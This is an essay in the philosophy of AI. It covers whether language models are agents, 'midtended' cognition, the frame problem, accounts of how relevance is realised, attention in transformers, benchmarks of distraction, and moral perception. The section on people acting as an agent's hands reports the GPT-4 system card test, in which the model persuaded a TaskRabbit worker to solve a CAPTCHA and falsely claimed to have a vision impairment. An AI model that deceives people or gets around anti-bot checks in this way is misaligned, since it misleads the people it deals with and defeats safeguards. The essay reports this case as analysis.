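They set three conditions for being an agent. The first two, which enactivists also hold, are that it maintains itself and that its norms come from doing so. The third is that it is the source of its interactions with its surroundings, so a patient whom a nurse turns over in bed has not acted, even if being turned is good for him. They think language models fail the first two conditions but partly meet the third, because a model takes in its own output as it goes along and so partly steers itself.

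Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks" because it compresses an enormous written culture into a form that people can converse with. Further training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. An answer about bicycle gears puts the steps in a sensible order because the people who wrote about gears had purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output "purpose-structured", but they deny that the model has any purpose of its own in producing it.

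Barandiaran and Almendros think the user supplies much of what makes an exchange with a chatbot feel like a conversation. People often carry on imaginary conversations with absent friends, filling in the replies themselves. A chatbot's replies come from outside, but the person still treats them as coming from somebody. They describe this as a phantom. The conversation is real for the woman with the bicycle, though on their account there is no other agent in it.

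They also say that a model has bodies of a kind, including the text it learned from ("corpus" is Latin for "body"), the machines it runs on and the labour of the people who sort its data. They admit that this stretches the word "body" a long way. None of these lets the model sense the bicycle, but they show how much human activity even the shortest answer relies on.

### Whose sentence is it?

Barandiaran and Almendros coined the word "midtended" for a closer kind of cooperation, halfway between what a person intends from within and what she extends into a tool. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a speaker who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but cannot find the word for Deleuze's writing. A colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker uses it to finish the sentence, and both the sentence and the opinion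 are still his.

They say that midtention takes place when three things are true:

- A system Y contributes to something that a person X is making.
- The contributions become part of X's own intentional making of it.
- X keeps some sense of being its author.

The contributions also have to be small. They call an exchange of whole products or units, such as pictures or paragraphs, "conversation", and they put most present uses of ChatGPT in that category. Midtention begins at the level of words, notes or pen strokes. So the bicycle repair is a conversation. It would be midtention if the woman later wrote up the repair for her cycling club and a program kept completing her phrases as she typed.

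A tool that drops out of the user's attention, as Heidegger's hammer does, may not be fully under her control. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket that corrects the player's swing. She may never notice the racket, even though it is altering her stroke. In the same way, the woman may type fluently and feel that every word is hers while the program steers her towards what other people usually write.

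This arrangement comes closer than any considered so far to giving the pair a meaning that neither party brought to it. She may discover what she wanted to say by accepting a phrase she would not have found herself. But the definition depends on her *sense* of authorship, which can be mistaken. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo allow that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or because they fear their own standards are lower than the machine's. If she accepts "check the indexing" without knowing what indexing is, she has gained a word without its meaning. On their account, the program gains nothing, because it has no intentions that her words could become part of.

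### When the user leaves

If the user supplies the chatbot's body, the chatbot should fail without the user. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it largely did. A person in a conversation can discard bad answers, but errors build up when nobody is there to do so. The two imagine a system that is 98 per cent accurate at making a cake and still puts eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Arithmetic supports their point if nothing corrects the errors. With a 98 per cent chance of success at each step, fifty independent steps all succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

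Agents have since become much better at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. The figure is the person's working time, not the model's, and the tasks are mostly in software. But an agent could hardly complete them if its errors simply accumulated. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again.

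In such work the agent acts on its surroundings and observes the results without relying on anyone's eyes or hands. A person sets the goal and may check the result at the end. The third claim is therefore true of the bicycle repair but false of much programming, where the agent has what Ma and Narayanan would call grounding in a digital environment.

The second claim also has a problem, because an agent can write many pages of notes and messages that nobody will ever read. If only a reader could give them meaning, they would be meaningless while they guided the work, like Lucie's score. A defender could reasonably reply that they are like a map in a locked drawer, which is still a map because somebody *could* read it. But someone who never reads the notes doesn't supply a body to them.

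Enactivists can accept all of this without changing their minds, because an agent that can work without a user still has nothing at stake in the work.

### People as an agent's hands

Physical tasks again require a person, who sometimes takes instructions from the agent. Ma and Narayanan imagine a money-earning agent that can tell its human helper to transfer funds or verify an identity. They argue that such an agent, if well built, could complete tasks as complex as any the helper could manage.

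OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a similar case on a small scale. In a test, the model, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Barandiaran and Almendros also note that apps such as Uber and Glovo already direct people's work.

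Suppose an agent manages a city's hire bicycles. It sends a mechanic to one of the stands and tells her to turn the barrel half a turn and report what happens. Her hands make the same movement as the first woman's did, and her report may use the same words. But the first woman was using the chatbot to mend her own bicycle, whereas the agent is using the mechanic to meet a target the hire company set.

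The mechanic supplies more than a body, because it is hard to follow an instruction without understanding it. To follow "Tighten it until the rattle stops," she has to know which noise counts as the rattle and when to give up. Ma and Narayanan describe the agent's communication with people as part of its grounding, and here the mechanic has most of the contact with the bicycle. Their example may still show that an agent can be intelligent without a body of its own, but it does not show that the work can be done without a body, or without somebody who knows what the instructions mean.

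They could reply that a company director also relies on other people to do physical work, and nobody concludes that she doesn't understand her business. But the director has handled objects all her life. Even if she has never adjusted a gear, she knows what it feels like to turn something too far. The agent has that knowledge, if at all, only from what people have written or recorded.

While adjusting the gears, the mechanic may also notice a crack in the frame that nobody asked her to look for. She would probably take the bicycle out of service, because she knows what could happen to the next rider. A robot arm that turned the barrel equally well would leave the bicycle in service unless something in the system identified the crack as important.

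## How does an agent pick out what is relevant?

When the mechanic noticed the crack, she could presumably also see the colour of the saddle, a poster behind the stand and many other irrelevant things, but she did not consider and reject each one. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of explaining this the frame problem. The name comes from a much narrower puzzle about logic, which dates from 1969.

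### What a planner has to be told

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes. For example, pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it (Lormand, 1998, *Frame Problem*).

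People assume that pressing a lamp's switch does not change who owns the lamp. The program cannot infer this from a statement about light, so somebody has to add a separate statement, called a frame axiom, that pressing the switch leaves the owner unchanged.

Suppose the program can toggle, sell, move or paint the lamp, and keeps track of whether it is lit, who owns it, where it is and what colour it is. If each action changes one fact, four statements cover all the changes. But there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of actions and facts, so the program needs another 12 statements, called frame axioms, to specify what does not change. With 100 actions that each change five of 1,000 facts, it would need 500 statements of change and 99,500 frame axioms.

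It would be better to have a single general rule that everything stays the same unless there is information to the contrary. Classical logic does not allow such a rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Once the program had concluded that the lamp was still in the hall, learning that somebody had moved it would not remove that conclusion. Logicians therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

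The new logics had problems too. In one well-known puzzle, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The natural conclusion is that the gun stayed loaded and Fred died. But the general rule equally allows that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived, since only one thing changes either way. Logicians found ways round this as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

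### The robots and the bomb

A program that can state what an action leaves unchanged may still lack a way to pick out which consequences are worth working out. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this with a story about robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery.

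The designers build a second robot that works out the implications of its actions before it acts, but there are so many that it is still working when the bomb goes off. They design a third to ignore the irrelevant implications. In the version of the story retold in Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), this robot is still identifying which implications to ignore when the bomb explodes.

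The third robot fails because it has to derive and examine each implication before it can dismiss it. Sorting the implications therefore takes as much work as following them all up. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the problem of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

People rarely have this trouble. Dennett describes making himself a midnight turkey sandwich, which requires him to know, among much else, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, though he would never normally think about it. He thought it implausible that people store such facts as separate statements, and that the real difficulty was organising knowledge so that the right piece is available at the right moment. Without that, he wrote, "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", however much it contains about cliffs and gravity.

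### Anything might bear on anything

Fodor argued that the problem arises whenever someone learns something new and has to work out what else to change her mind about, so it isn't specific to robots or even to action. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, explains the point with a football match. Tonight's result is very relevant to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend supports the winning team and drinks too much whenever it wins, though the two would otherwise seem unrelated. Given suitable background beliefs, any belief can bear on any other, so nobody can list in advance what will matter. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons later found the same difficulty in moral judgement.

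Fodor contrasted general reasoning with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Her visual system does not use what she knows about the lines. It draws on a small, fixed body of information, which keeps its work manageable, whereas general reasoning can draw on anything she knows.

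Fodor used this to argue against computational theories of reasoning. He held that a computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it works on, such as their shapes. Relevance is a global property, which depends on everything else a person believes. To be sure of judging it correctly, a computer would therefore have to consult all of the person's beliefs, which would take far too long. Yet people judge relevance quickly and fairly well. Since Fodor thought the computational theory was the only plausible theory of the mind, he doubted that cognitive science would ever explain general reasoning.

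The weak step is the demand for certainty. As the philosopher Richard Samuels objected, people do not consult everything they believe, and they often miss things. They may rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually turn up something useful. Fodor replied that choosing the right heuristic is itself a problem of relevance, which leads to a regress. But people do not need to choose a heuristic if a few simple features of a situation can trigger one automatically.

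### Which versions are solved?

Chow accepts that heuristics keep thinking manageable but denies that this explains how an agent picks out what is relevant. Someone who answered every question by looking at the top three items on her shopping list would never be overwhelmed, but she would almost never find anything helpful. He therefore distinguishes six problems that writers have conflated.

| Version | What it asks | Chow's verdict |
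|---|---|---|
| AI frame problem | How can a program state compactly that an action leaves most things unchanged? | Reports the view that logicians have solved it, without judging it himself |
| Update problem | Which beliefs should change when new information arrives? | A special case of the general problem below |
| Generalized relevance problem | Of everything that could bear on a task, what does? | Contains the next two problems |
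| Computational relevance problem | How can a system limit what it considers without an enormous search? | Heuristics can solve it |
| Epistemological relevance problem | How does a system consider mostly what is relevant and little else? | People do not solve it and can manage without solving it |
| Representational relevance problem | How does a system organise its knowledge so that it can get at the right piece when it needs it? | People solve it, but nobody understands how |

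He illustrates the last one with a bookcase. Someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* among hundreds of books can find it quickly if the owner has arranged them by author, and fairly quickly if by genre. If the books are in random order, no clever method will help much. Similarly, a heuristic works well only when something has already organised the knowledge it searches.

Chow's claim that people do not solve the epistemological problem is less convincing. His reason is that they can never be sure they have missed nothing relevant. But he defines the problem as how a system considers *mostly* what is relevant, and by that standard the mechanic did well. Chow suggests that people succeed in such cases because their minds keep track of things in the world, so the connections between their ideas come to reflect real connections between things. He calls this a gesture towards a solution,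 and it does not explain what kind of system could come to organise its ideas in this way.

### A world already sorted

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had created much of the difficulty for themselves. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their uses would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus objected that the hard part was knowing which facts mattered in a given situation, not storing them. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces Dreyfus's diagnosis to his reading of Heidegger. According to this diagnosis, the frame problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A machine that starts from a neutral description of a room has to work out afterwards what is relevant, and every rule for doing so needs a further rule about when it applies.

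Dreyfus thinks that people's bodies, needs and skills shape what they perceive, so they never start from a neutral description. A hungry woman coming home sees the fridge before the wallpaper. An experienced cyclist feels at once that her brakes are soft, without going through a list of possible faults.

Dreyfus's account describes well what skilled activity is like, but it may not explain it. The woman's kitchen might look already sorted because her brain has just done a lot of sorting without her awareness, in which case we still need to explain how the brain does it. The account is also most persuasive for familiar situations. If the woman smells gas while she is cooking, the smell has to stand out even though it has nothing to do with her skill at making omelettes.

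His argument depends on the claim that relevance is part of perception rather than a judgment added later. Even if that is right, the argument rules out machines only if perceiving this way requires bodily needs and skills. A trained network might also respond to some features of a scene and not others from the start, without ever producing a neutral description of it.

### Is relevance beyond computation?

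In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue for a very strong version of the missing assumption, which is that every living thing, from bacteria upwards, can work out what is relevant to it and that no algorithm can.

They distinguish small worlds from large ones. A chess program operates in a small world, where somebody has specified the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where problems rarely come already defined. The same water poses different problems for different organisms. To a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise is so much larger that it hardly notices the water's stickiness, but it has to cope with the flow. Relevance therefore lies in the relation between the organism and the water, not simply in either one.

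Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn part of its large world into a small one. Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm could not do this. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant, and the relevant features share no property by which a program could recognise them. Treating the task as a search also leads to a regress, because the program needs limits on where to search, and finding the right limits is another search that needs limits of its own.

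They argue that organisms escape this problem because organisms have goals of their own, the first of which is to keep producing themselves. They combine this enactivist starting point with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's mathematical conjecture that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose processes produce one another, as those of a living cell do.

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that an algorithm always works inside a frame that somebody else has fixed. Jaeger and colleagues say this also holds for machine learning, where the frame is merely less direct. They are right in the sense that engineers fix a language model's token vocabulary and training objective. But people can describe almost any situation in those tokens, including ones no engineer thought of, so the fixed vocabulary does not determine what the model can treat as relevant.

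The regress is also less of a threat than it seems. Jaeger and colleagues say that the bacterium swims towards sugar by an automatism that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. If trial and error can stop the regress by giving a bacterium its starting point, it is hard to see why training could not do the same for a program. They allow that an algorithm can imitate parts of the process and deny only that it can capture the whole. But Chow, for different reasons, thinks that people do not achieve complete relevance either.

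They could answer that the bacterium's ancestors lived or died by the results. That is true, but the argument then depends on their second premise, that nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own. They write that the problem of relevance does not even arise for algorithms, since nothing is good or bad for an algorithm. A person who accepts this premise can reach the conclusion without relying on Rosen, even if a computer could perfectly simulate a cell.

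### Could habits be enough?

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, agree that relevance requires norms that belong to the agent, but they do not think these norms must come from metabolism. Because a self-producing machine is so hard to build, they suggest building robots with self-sustaining habits instead.

Their examples are smoking and drinking coffee first thing in the morning. Neither is needed for survival, and smoking is harmful, but each habit sustains itself because repeating it maintains the patterns in the nerves, muscles and surroundings that it depends on. If the person stops for long enough, the habit may die out, so it is precarious somewhat as an organism is. The habit also gives her a standard for judging situations. To a smoker, an empty packet is a problem and a lighter on the table is an opportunity. A robot with habits of this kind would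 judge situations by whether they let it continue those habits, and would not have to search everything it knew to find out what mattered.

To model such an agent mathematically, Kiverstein and his co-authors use the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy is roughly the mismatch between the sensory states a system expects and those it gets. The principle applies so widely that even two pendulums on the same beam can count as reducing free energy when they gradually fall into step. Reducing free energy therefore cannot be enough for agency. They look for a more demanding process, which they call adaptive active inference, in which a system chooses among sequences of actions based on the free energy it expects from each. A good choice brings about what the agent prefers, reduces its uncertainty, or does some of both.

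Suppose a robot is choosing between a charger it knows and an unexplored room. In arbitrary units, the charger scores 8 for satisfying the robot's preferences and 0 for new information, while the room scores 5 and 4. The room therefore has the higher total, 9 to 8. This calculation shows how the robot could weigh the two options, but not why it was considering those two. Kiverstein and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty, and say that researchers have avoided it in most models of this kind by specifying the options beforehand.

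They only hypothesize that an agent with the right habits would seldom face the problem. They assume that the agent's past activity has already made its present surroundings meaningful. That is plausible for a smoker in a café she knows, but less so when she meets something new. Habit can also hide what matters, as when she finds a lighter more interesting than her cough. Unlike Jaeger's proposal, theirs would allow a robot without a metabolism to find things relevant on its own account, if self-sustaining habits are enough.

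### What attention weighs

Language models often pick out the right part of a long text, though they have no metabolism and, in ordinary use, no habits that must be repeated to persist. They do this largely through a mechanism called attention, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues made the basis of a new kind of network in 2017.

Take the sentence "The mechanic leaned the bicycle against the wall because its chain had snapped." When the network processes "its", it computes a list of numbers called a query from that word's vector, and a list called a key from the vector of each word so far. It then compares the query with each key to get a score, which is higher the better they match. Suppose the scores are 2 for "bicycle", 1 for "mechanic" and 0 for "wall", and ignore the other words. The network converts each score *s* into a weight:

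weight = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the words)

The weights are about 0.67 for "bicycle", 0.24 for "mechanic" and 0.09 for "wall". The network adds information from each word to the vector for "its" in these proportions, so the vector now reflects mainly the bicycle. A large model repeats this many times across its layers, with different queries and keys.

During training, the network's weights shift towards values that produce matches like the one between "its" and "bicycle" here, because such matches improve the network's predictions. No engineer writes a rule for them. Fodor complained that programmers decided "case by case" which properties to include, and Chow made a similar complaint about search engines, whose designers had settled beforehand what was relevant to what. The designers of a language model choose the training text and the objective, but training determines most of what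 is relevant to what.

In Chow's terms, attention deals with part of the computational problem by brute force. In its basic form, it compares each token with every token before it, which takes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about five billion for 100,000. Dennett's third robot failed because it attempted this kind of exhaustive check, but fast chips make it feasible here. The model does not, however, search fact by fact through what it has learned from its training text. Training has organised the weights so that a prompt brings some of that knowledge to bear and leaves the rest unused.

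Fodor argued that computation responds only to local properties, but these networks compute a word's contribution from the other words around it. He could fairly reply that a prompt is far smaller than a person's whole system of beliefs, though his argument did not depend on size.

The word "attention" also misleadingly suggests concern. An attention weight measures how much one vector contributes to another. It is not a reliable sign of relevance either, because some parts of a model put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. If a prompt mentions a bomb in the user's room, the model may well give "bomb" a large weight and output a warning. But the bomb threatens the user, not the model, and the model outputs the warning because its training rewarded answers people found helpful.

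Clark's point about the single neuron applies here too, since a whole system may have a property that none of its parts has. But this does not show that the system has a stake in anything. A model's success at selecting what is relevant cannot settle for whom those things are relevant.

### Tests of relevance

Researchers can at least measure success at the first question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gives 13 models written versions of both problems, five times each, without worked examples. In the frame task, the model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down, mimosa is in flower, an apartment building might collapse, and trains are running late. It has to say which facts affect the route to the library and which it can ignore. Oka then closes the path by the café and adds a train journey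 to a museum, so the late trains, which the model could ignore at first, become relevant.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o averaged 53.6 and 47.0 points out of 60, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 44.6, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41.0. The small open models averaged 28.0 or less. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to both problems.

The evidence for this is limited. GPT-4o did all the grading and was also one of the models being tested, though the answers it graded were labelled with numbers instead of model names. No people took the test or checked the scores. Oka collected only five answers per model, so did not test for statistical significance, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The design also leaves out the hardest part of the frame problem, because the task had already reduced a city to ten facts and the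 models were told that some of them could be ignored.

The grounding task tests its target less directly. It describes an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and asks the model to write a story about it and describe its emotions. The leading models all scored higher on this task than on the frame task. But a coherent story connects "kluben" only with other words, which Harnad's learner could already do with her dictionary.

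Even the original, technical problem has reappeared in a new form. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model tracks how a situation changes over a series of actions. It relates the models' errors to the frame problem and to the related problems of working out an action's indirect effects and listing everything required for the action to succeed. R1's mistake with the wagon was a failure to work out indirect effects. With the method, DeepSeek-V3 did consistently well on three benchmarks, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse than with ordinary prompting. Logicians have ways to guarantee that switching on a lamp doesn't change who owns it, but learning from examples alone doesn't give a network that guarantee.

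In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models by inserting irrelevant remarks into school mathematics problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by up to 65 per cent.

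In July 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, can make more of such mistakes when they reason for longer. They asked simple questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant details about probabilities. The Claude models they tested became more distracted the longer they reasoned, which resembles Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to mistake a question for a familiar puzzle that it resembled.

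*An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) lists distraction among models' failings, and doubts that added techniques can fully overcome the inherent limits of attention-based networks. The difference between the Claude and OpenAI models is weak evidence against blaming those limits for distraction, since both families presumably rely on attention. Training seems to account for much of the difference. Long software tasks are evidence that agents can pick out what is relevant, because an agent that completes work that would take a skilled person many hours has to repeatedly find the few relevant files among a great many.

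In all these tests, the model is given a task, and a fact is relevant if it bears on that task. The kiwis' size is irrelevant because the question asks how many there are. The mechanic was told to stop a rattle, and the crack had nothing to do with the rattle, but it mattered because it could endanger a rider she would probably never meet.

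## How do people notice, or miss, what matters morally?

John and Joan are sitting on an underground train with no free seats. A woman holding two full shopping bags is standing near them. Both can see her equally well, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. The philosopher Lawrence Blum used this example in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) to show what moral theories leave out when they concentrate on how to choose between actions. John may have excellent principles and apply them well, but they won't help the woman if he never realises that there is a choice to make.

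The woman's discomfort has moral salience for Joan, meaning it stands out to her as bearing on what she ought to do. How this happens is hard to explain for two reasons. First, nobody can list in advance all the features of a situation that might matter morally, because almost anything can. The colour of a man's shoelaces normally doesn't matter morally, but it does if he has promised to wear yellow ones. Second, even a complete list would not be enough, because John would still have to notice that something on it applied to the woman in front of him.

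### Describing what one is doing

The difficulty is especially clear in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. His best-known test is whether everybody could act on a person's maxim, the rule that person is acting on. But *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) explains that the test only works on a maxim somebody has already formulated, and formulating one means deciding which features of the situation to include.

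The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, refilling the water supply or poisoning the people inside. The first description passes Kant's test, because everybody could move their arms, but the last one seems to fail, and he can't use the test to decide which description to use.

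Jonathan Dancy showed how one more fact can reverse a moral verdict. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment for a crime. If the court convicted an innocent person, it is wrong after all. A nonmonotonic logic could handle these reversals, but only once somebody had supplied the fact about the wrongful conviction.

The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this line of criticism confuses the spectator with the person who has to act. In her view, practical judgment is about an action that does not exist yet, so there is nothing to perceive. She accepts that someone who doesn't notice bullying cannot consider whether to stop it, but she treats noticing as a preliminary. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing something as bullying, and not as teasing, already suggests that one should step in. Even if noticing is only a preliminary, the problem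 is no smaller, because John's failure to notice still leaves the woman standing.

### Murdoch on attention

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought most of moral life takes place before anybody makes a choice. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law, M, who finds her son's wife, D, common, noisy and tiresomely childish. M is always polite to her. After D moves abroad or dies, M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually starts to see D as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. M's behaviour doesn't change, but Murdoch thinks M has achieved something morally important.

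Murdoch called this kind of looking "attention", a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. It means looking at a particular person patiently, justly and lovingly, and the main obstacle to it is the self, with its fantasies and grievances. Murdoch described the freedom involved as "a small piecemeal business which goes on all the time". On this view, Joan sees the woman's discomfort at once because she has been looking at other people this way for years.

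*Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* asks whether M really perceives D differently or whether Murdoch's talk of vision is only a metaphor. It also asks what makes M's new view of D more accurate than her old one. The second question is more pressing, because a mother-in-law who wanted to think well of the family could also look again and find charms D lacked. M has little to check her new view against, since D is no longer there.

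Murdoch's advice is also easier for M to follow than for John. M knows where to look again because she knows that she dislikes her daughter-in-law, whereas John does not know that he has missed anything.

### McDowell's kind person

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as "a sort of perceptual capacity". On his account, a kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness, and she acts kindly only because the situation calls for it. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation to motivate her, the act would not be an example of kindness.

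This capacity has to cover more than other people's feelings. Suppose a teacher could spare one pupil's feelings only by giving him a prize that another pupil has earned. A truly kind teacher would see that the other pupil's right to the prize matters more here, so she needs to be sensitive to fairness too. Since a situation can involve any two virtues in this way, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. He regards virtue as a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require.

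McDowell denies that anyone could write down what the virtuous person knows as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, a case would eventually come up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people can still judge consistently from one case to the next without such rules. A pupil who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers were compatible with his going on in this way. Even in arithmetic, most people go on in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Moral judgment also depends on a shared sense of this kind, so McDowell thinks it is no worse off than arithmetic.

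McDowell applies the idea to someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She cares about both friends and parties, and no fixed ranking of the two would give the right answer every evening. She decides by seeing which fact stands out, and McDowell calls this the "perception of saliences". If she is virtuous, her friend's trouble silences the attractions of the party, so that here and now they give her no reason to go, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

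McDowell considers the objection that perception only tells people how things are, and that something else, such as a desire, has to move them to act. He replies that a person who fails to do the right thing has not seen the situation quite as the virtuous person sees it, because a contrary desire has clouded her view. This lets him hold that seeing a situation correctly is enough to move someone to act, but it makes his account hard to test. If everyone who walks past a person in need counts as not having fully seen the need, no observation could show that someone saw it fully and still walked past.

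### Rules learned in childhood

The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman accepted in 1985 that people need to notice the right features before they can apply Kant's test. She suggested that "rules of moral salience" help them do so. These rules mark certain things, such as lying, stealing, ending a life or helping, as calling for moral thought, but they are not duties themselves. People acquire them through upbringing and education, so the rules vary between cultures. John's parents, for example, may have taught him to be alert to lies but never mentioned tired strangers.

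The example of the yellow shoelaces comes from *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020), which uses it against Herman. No child learns a rule about shoelaces. Herman could say that the rule about promises covers them, but Tsu points out that a man who takes promises seriously may still fail to notice his laces after a long day at work. He changes them as soon as his girlfriend reminds him, so he had the rule, but it was not enough to make him notice. The rules can also pick out things that do not matter, such as lying in a card game that consists of bluffing.

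Neither objection refutes Herman's view. She did not expect her rules to include every exception, and a tired man can have a lapse and still have the rule, just as someone can make a slip of the tongue and still know the grammar. But the lapse does show that what people notice depends on their condition at the time as well as on what they have learned.

People sometimes notice more than their teachers did, which would be hard to explain if noticing depended entirely on upbringing. Vaccarino Bremner explains it with what Kant called reflective judgment, in which a person starts from a particular case and looks for a concept to fit it. Suppose a man grew up in a family that made fun of people's accents. One day he sees a colleague stop smiling at such a joke, and he begins to think of the jokes as humiliating. The particular case has changed the principle he goes by. This plausibly describes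 how people outgrow their upbringing, though it still depends on the man noticing his colleague's reaction.

### From the frame problem to moral principles

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons connect these disputes with the frame problem. Attempts to explain human judgments of relevance by programmable rules have long failed, and Horgan and Timmons take this as a lesson about how people think. They argue that it favours the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture moral norms and that people can master these norms without such principles.

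The step to the claim about the norms themselves is doubtful. In chess, an exact rule defines checkmate, but no player could list every feature of a position that might affect whether she wins. A moral theory could have the same structure. Utilitarians hold that the right action is always the one that produces the most well-being. If they are correct, anything can be morally relevant, even shoelaces or football results, yet the principle has no exceptions. The open-endedness of relevance is therefore not a good reason to reject utilitarianism, though there may be others.

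The claim about mastery is stronger. As Tsu says, people laugh at a joke without inferring from a rule that it is funny, and Joan need not have inferred anything either. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that a network of neurons could learn from typical examples of, say, cruelty, and then respond to new cases according to how closely they resemble those examples. But a computer can run such a network, so the failure of explicit rules does not show that computation in general fails, and it does not by itself set people apart from machines.

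Morally wise people reliably notice what matters, even though their minds are finite. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge infer from this that the features that can matter must be few enough to state in a manageable set of rules, with the exceptions built in.

Tsu applies this to promises. People should keep a promise unless somebody forced them to make it. But a promise not to harm innocent people may count even if it was forced. A promise to kill a friend's enemy does not count, nor does one that the other person has asked to be released from. The list of exceptions keeps growing, and promising is only one topic among many. Tsu adds that when he promises to meet his wife for dinner, it never occurs to him to check whether she forced him to. He says a finite person can manage without the list because only a few of the features that could matter are present on any one occasion.

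A railway carriage contains advertisements, coats, conversations and dozens of other passengers, and Joan had to pick out one woman's discomfort from all of this. Tsu says the frame problem is a problem for AI but not for human beings, who can normally tell quickly what is relevant. Even if he is right that people do this well, he has not explained how they do it.

### Do people see wrongness?

Philosophers who speak of moral perception may mean that people see wrongness itself. In a well-known example by Gilbert Harman, somebody turns a corner and finds a group of youths setting fire to a cat. She seems to recognize that this is wrong without having to work it out. *Seeing Wrongness* (Toribio, 2024) reviews the objections to saying that she literally sees the wrongness. Wrongness has no characteristic look, and it is hard to understand how it could affect the eye. A passer-by with normal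 eyesight could also watch the same scene and see nothing wrong.

Vance and Werner propose, more modestly, that perception picks out ordinary features that make a moral difference. When a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the redness of the light is not a moral property, but a morally sensitive witness will attend to it. On this view, the morally relevant features stand out to her, but she does not perceive wrongness itself.

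In 2014, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel showed people words so briefly that they were only just visible. Participants correctly identified moral words more often than other words, which suggested that vision is tuned to morality. But Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl then got the same result with words about fashion, such as "pyjamas", and with words about transport. Reading one word probably makes related words easier to recognise, as "doctor" does for "nurse". This is a memory effect and isn't specific to morality.

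Vance and Werner also cite a study in which participants saw a different picture with each eye. Participants stayed aware of a neutral face for longer if they had earlier read something bad about the person. Toribio suspects that memory explains this result too, since people remember most kinds of bad news better than good news. She acknowledges that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with bad news that was not about behaviour, so her explanation remains a conjecture.

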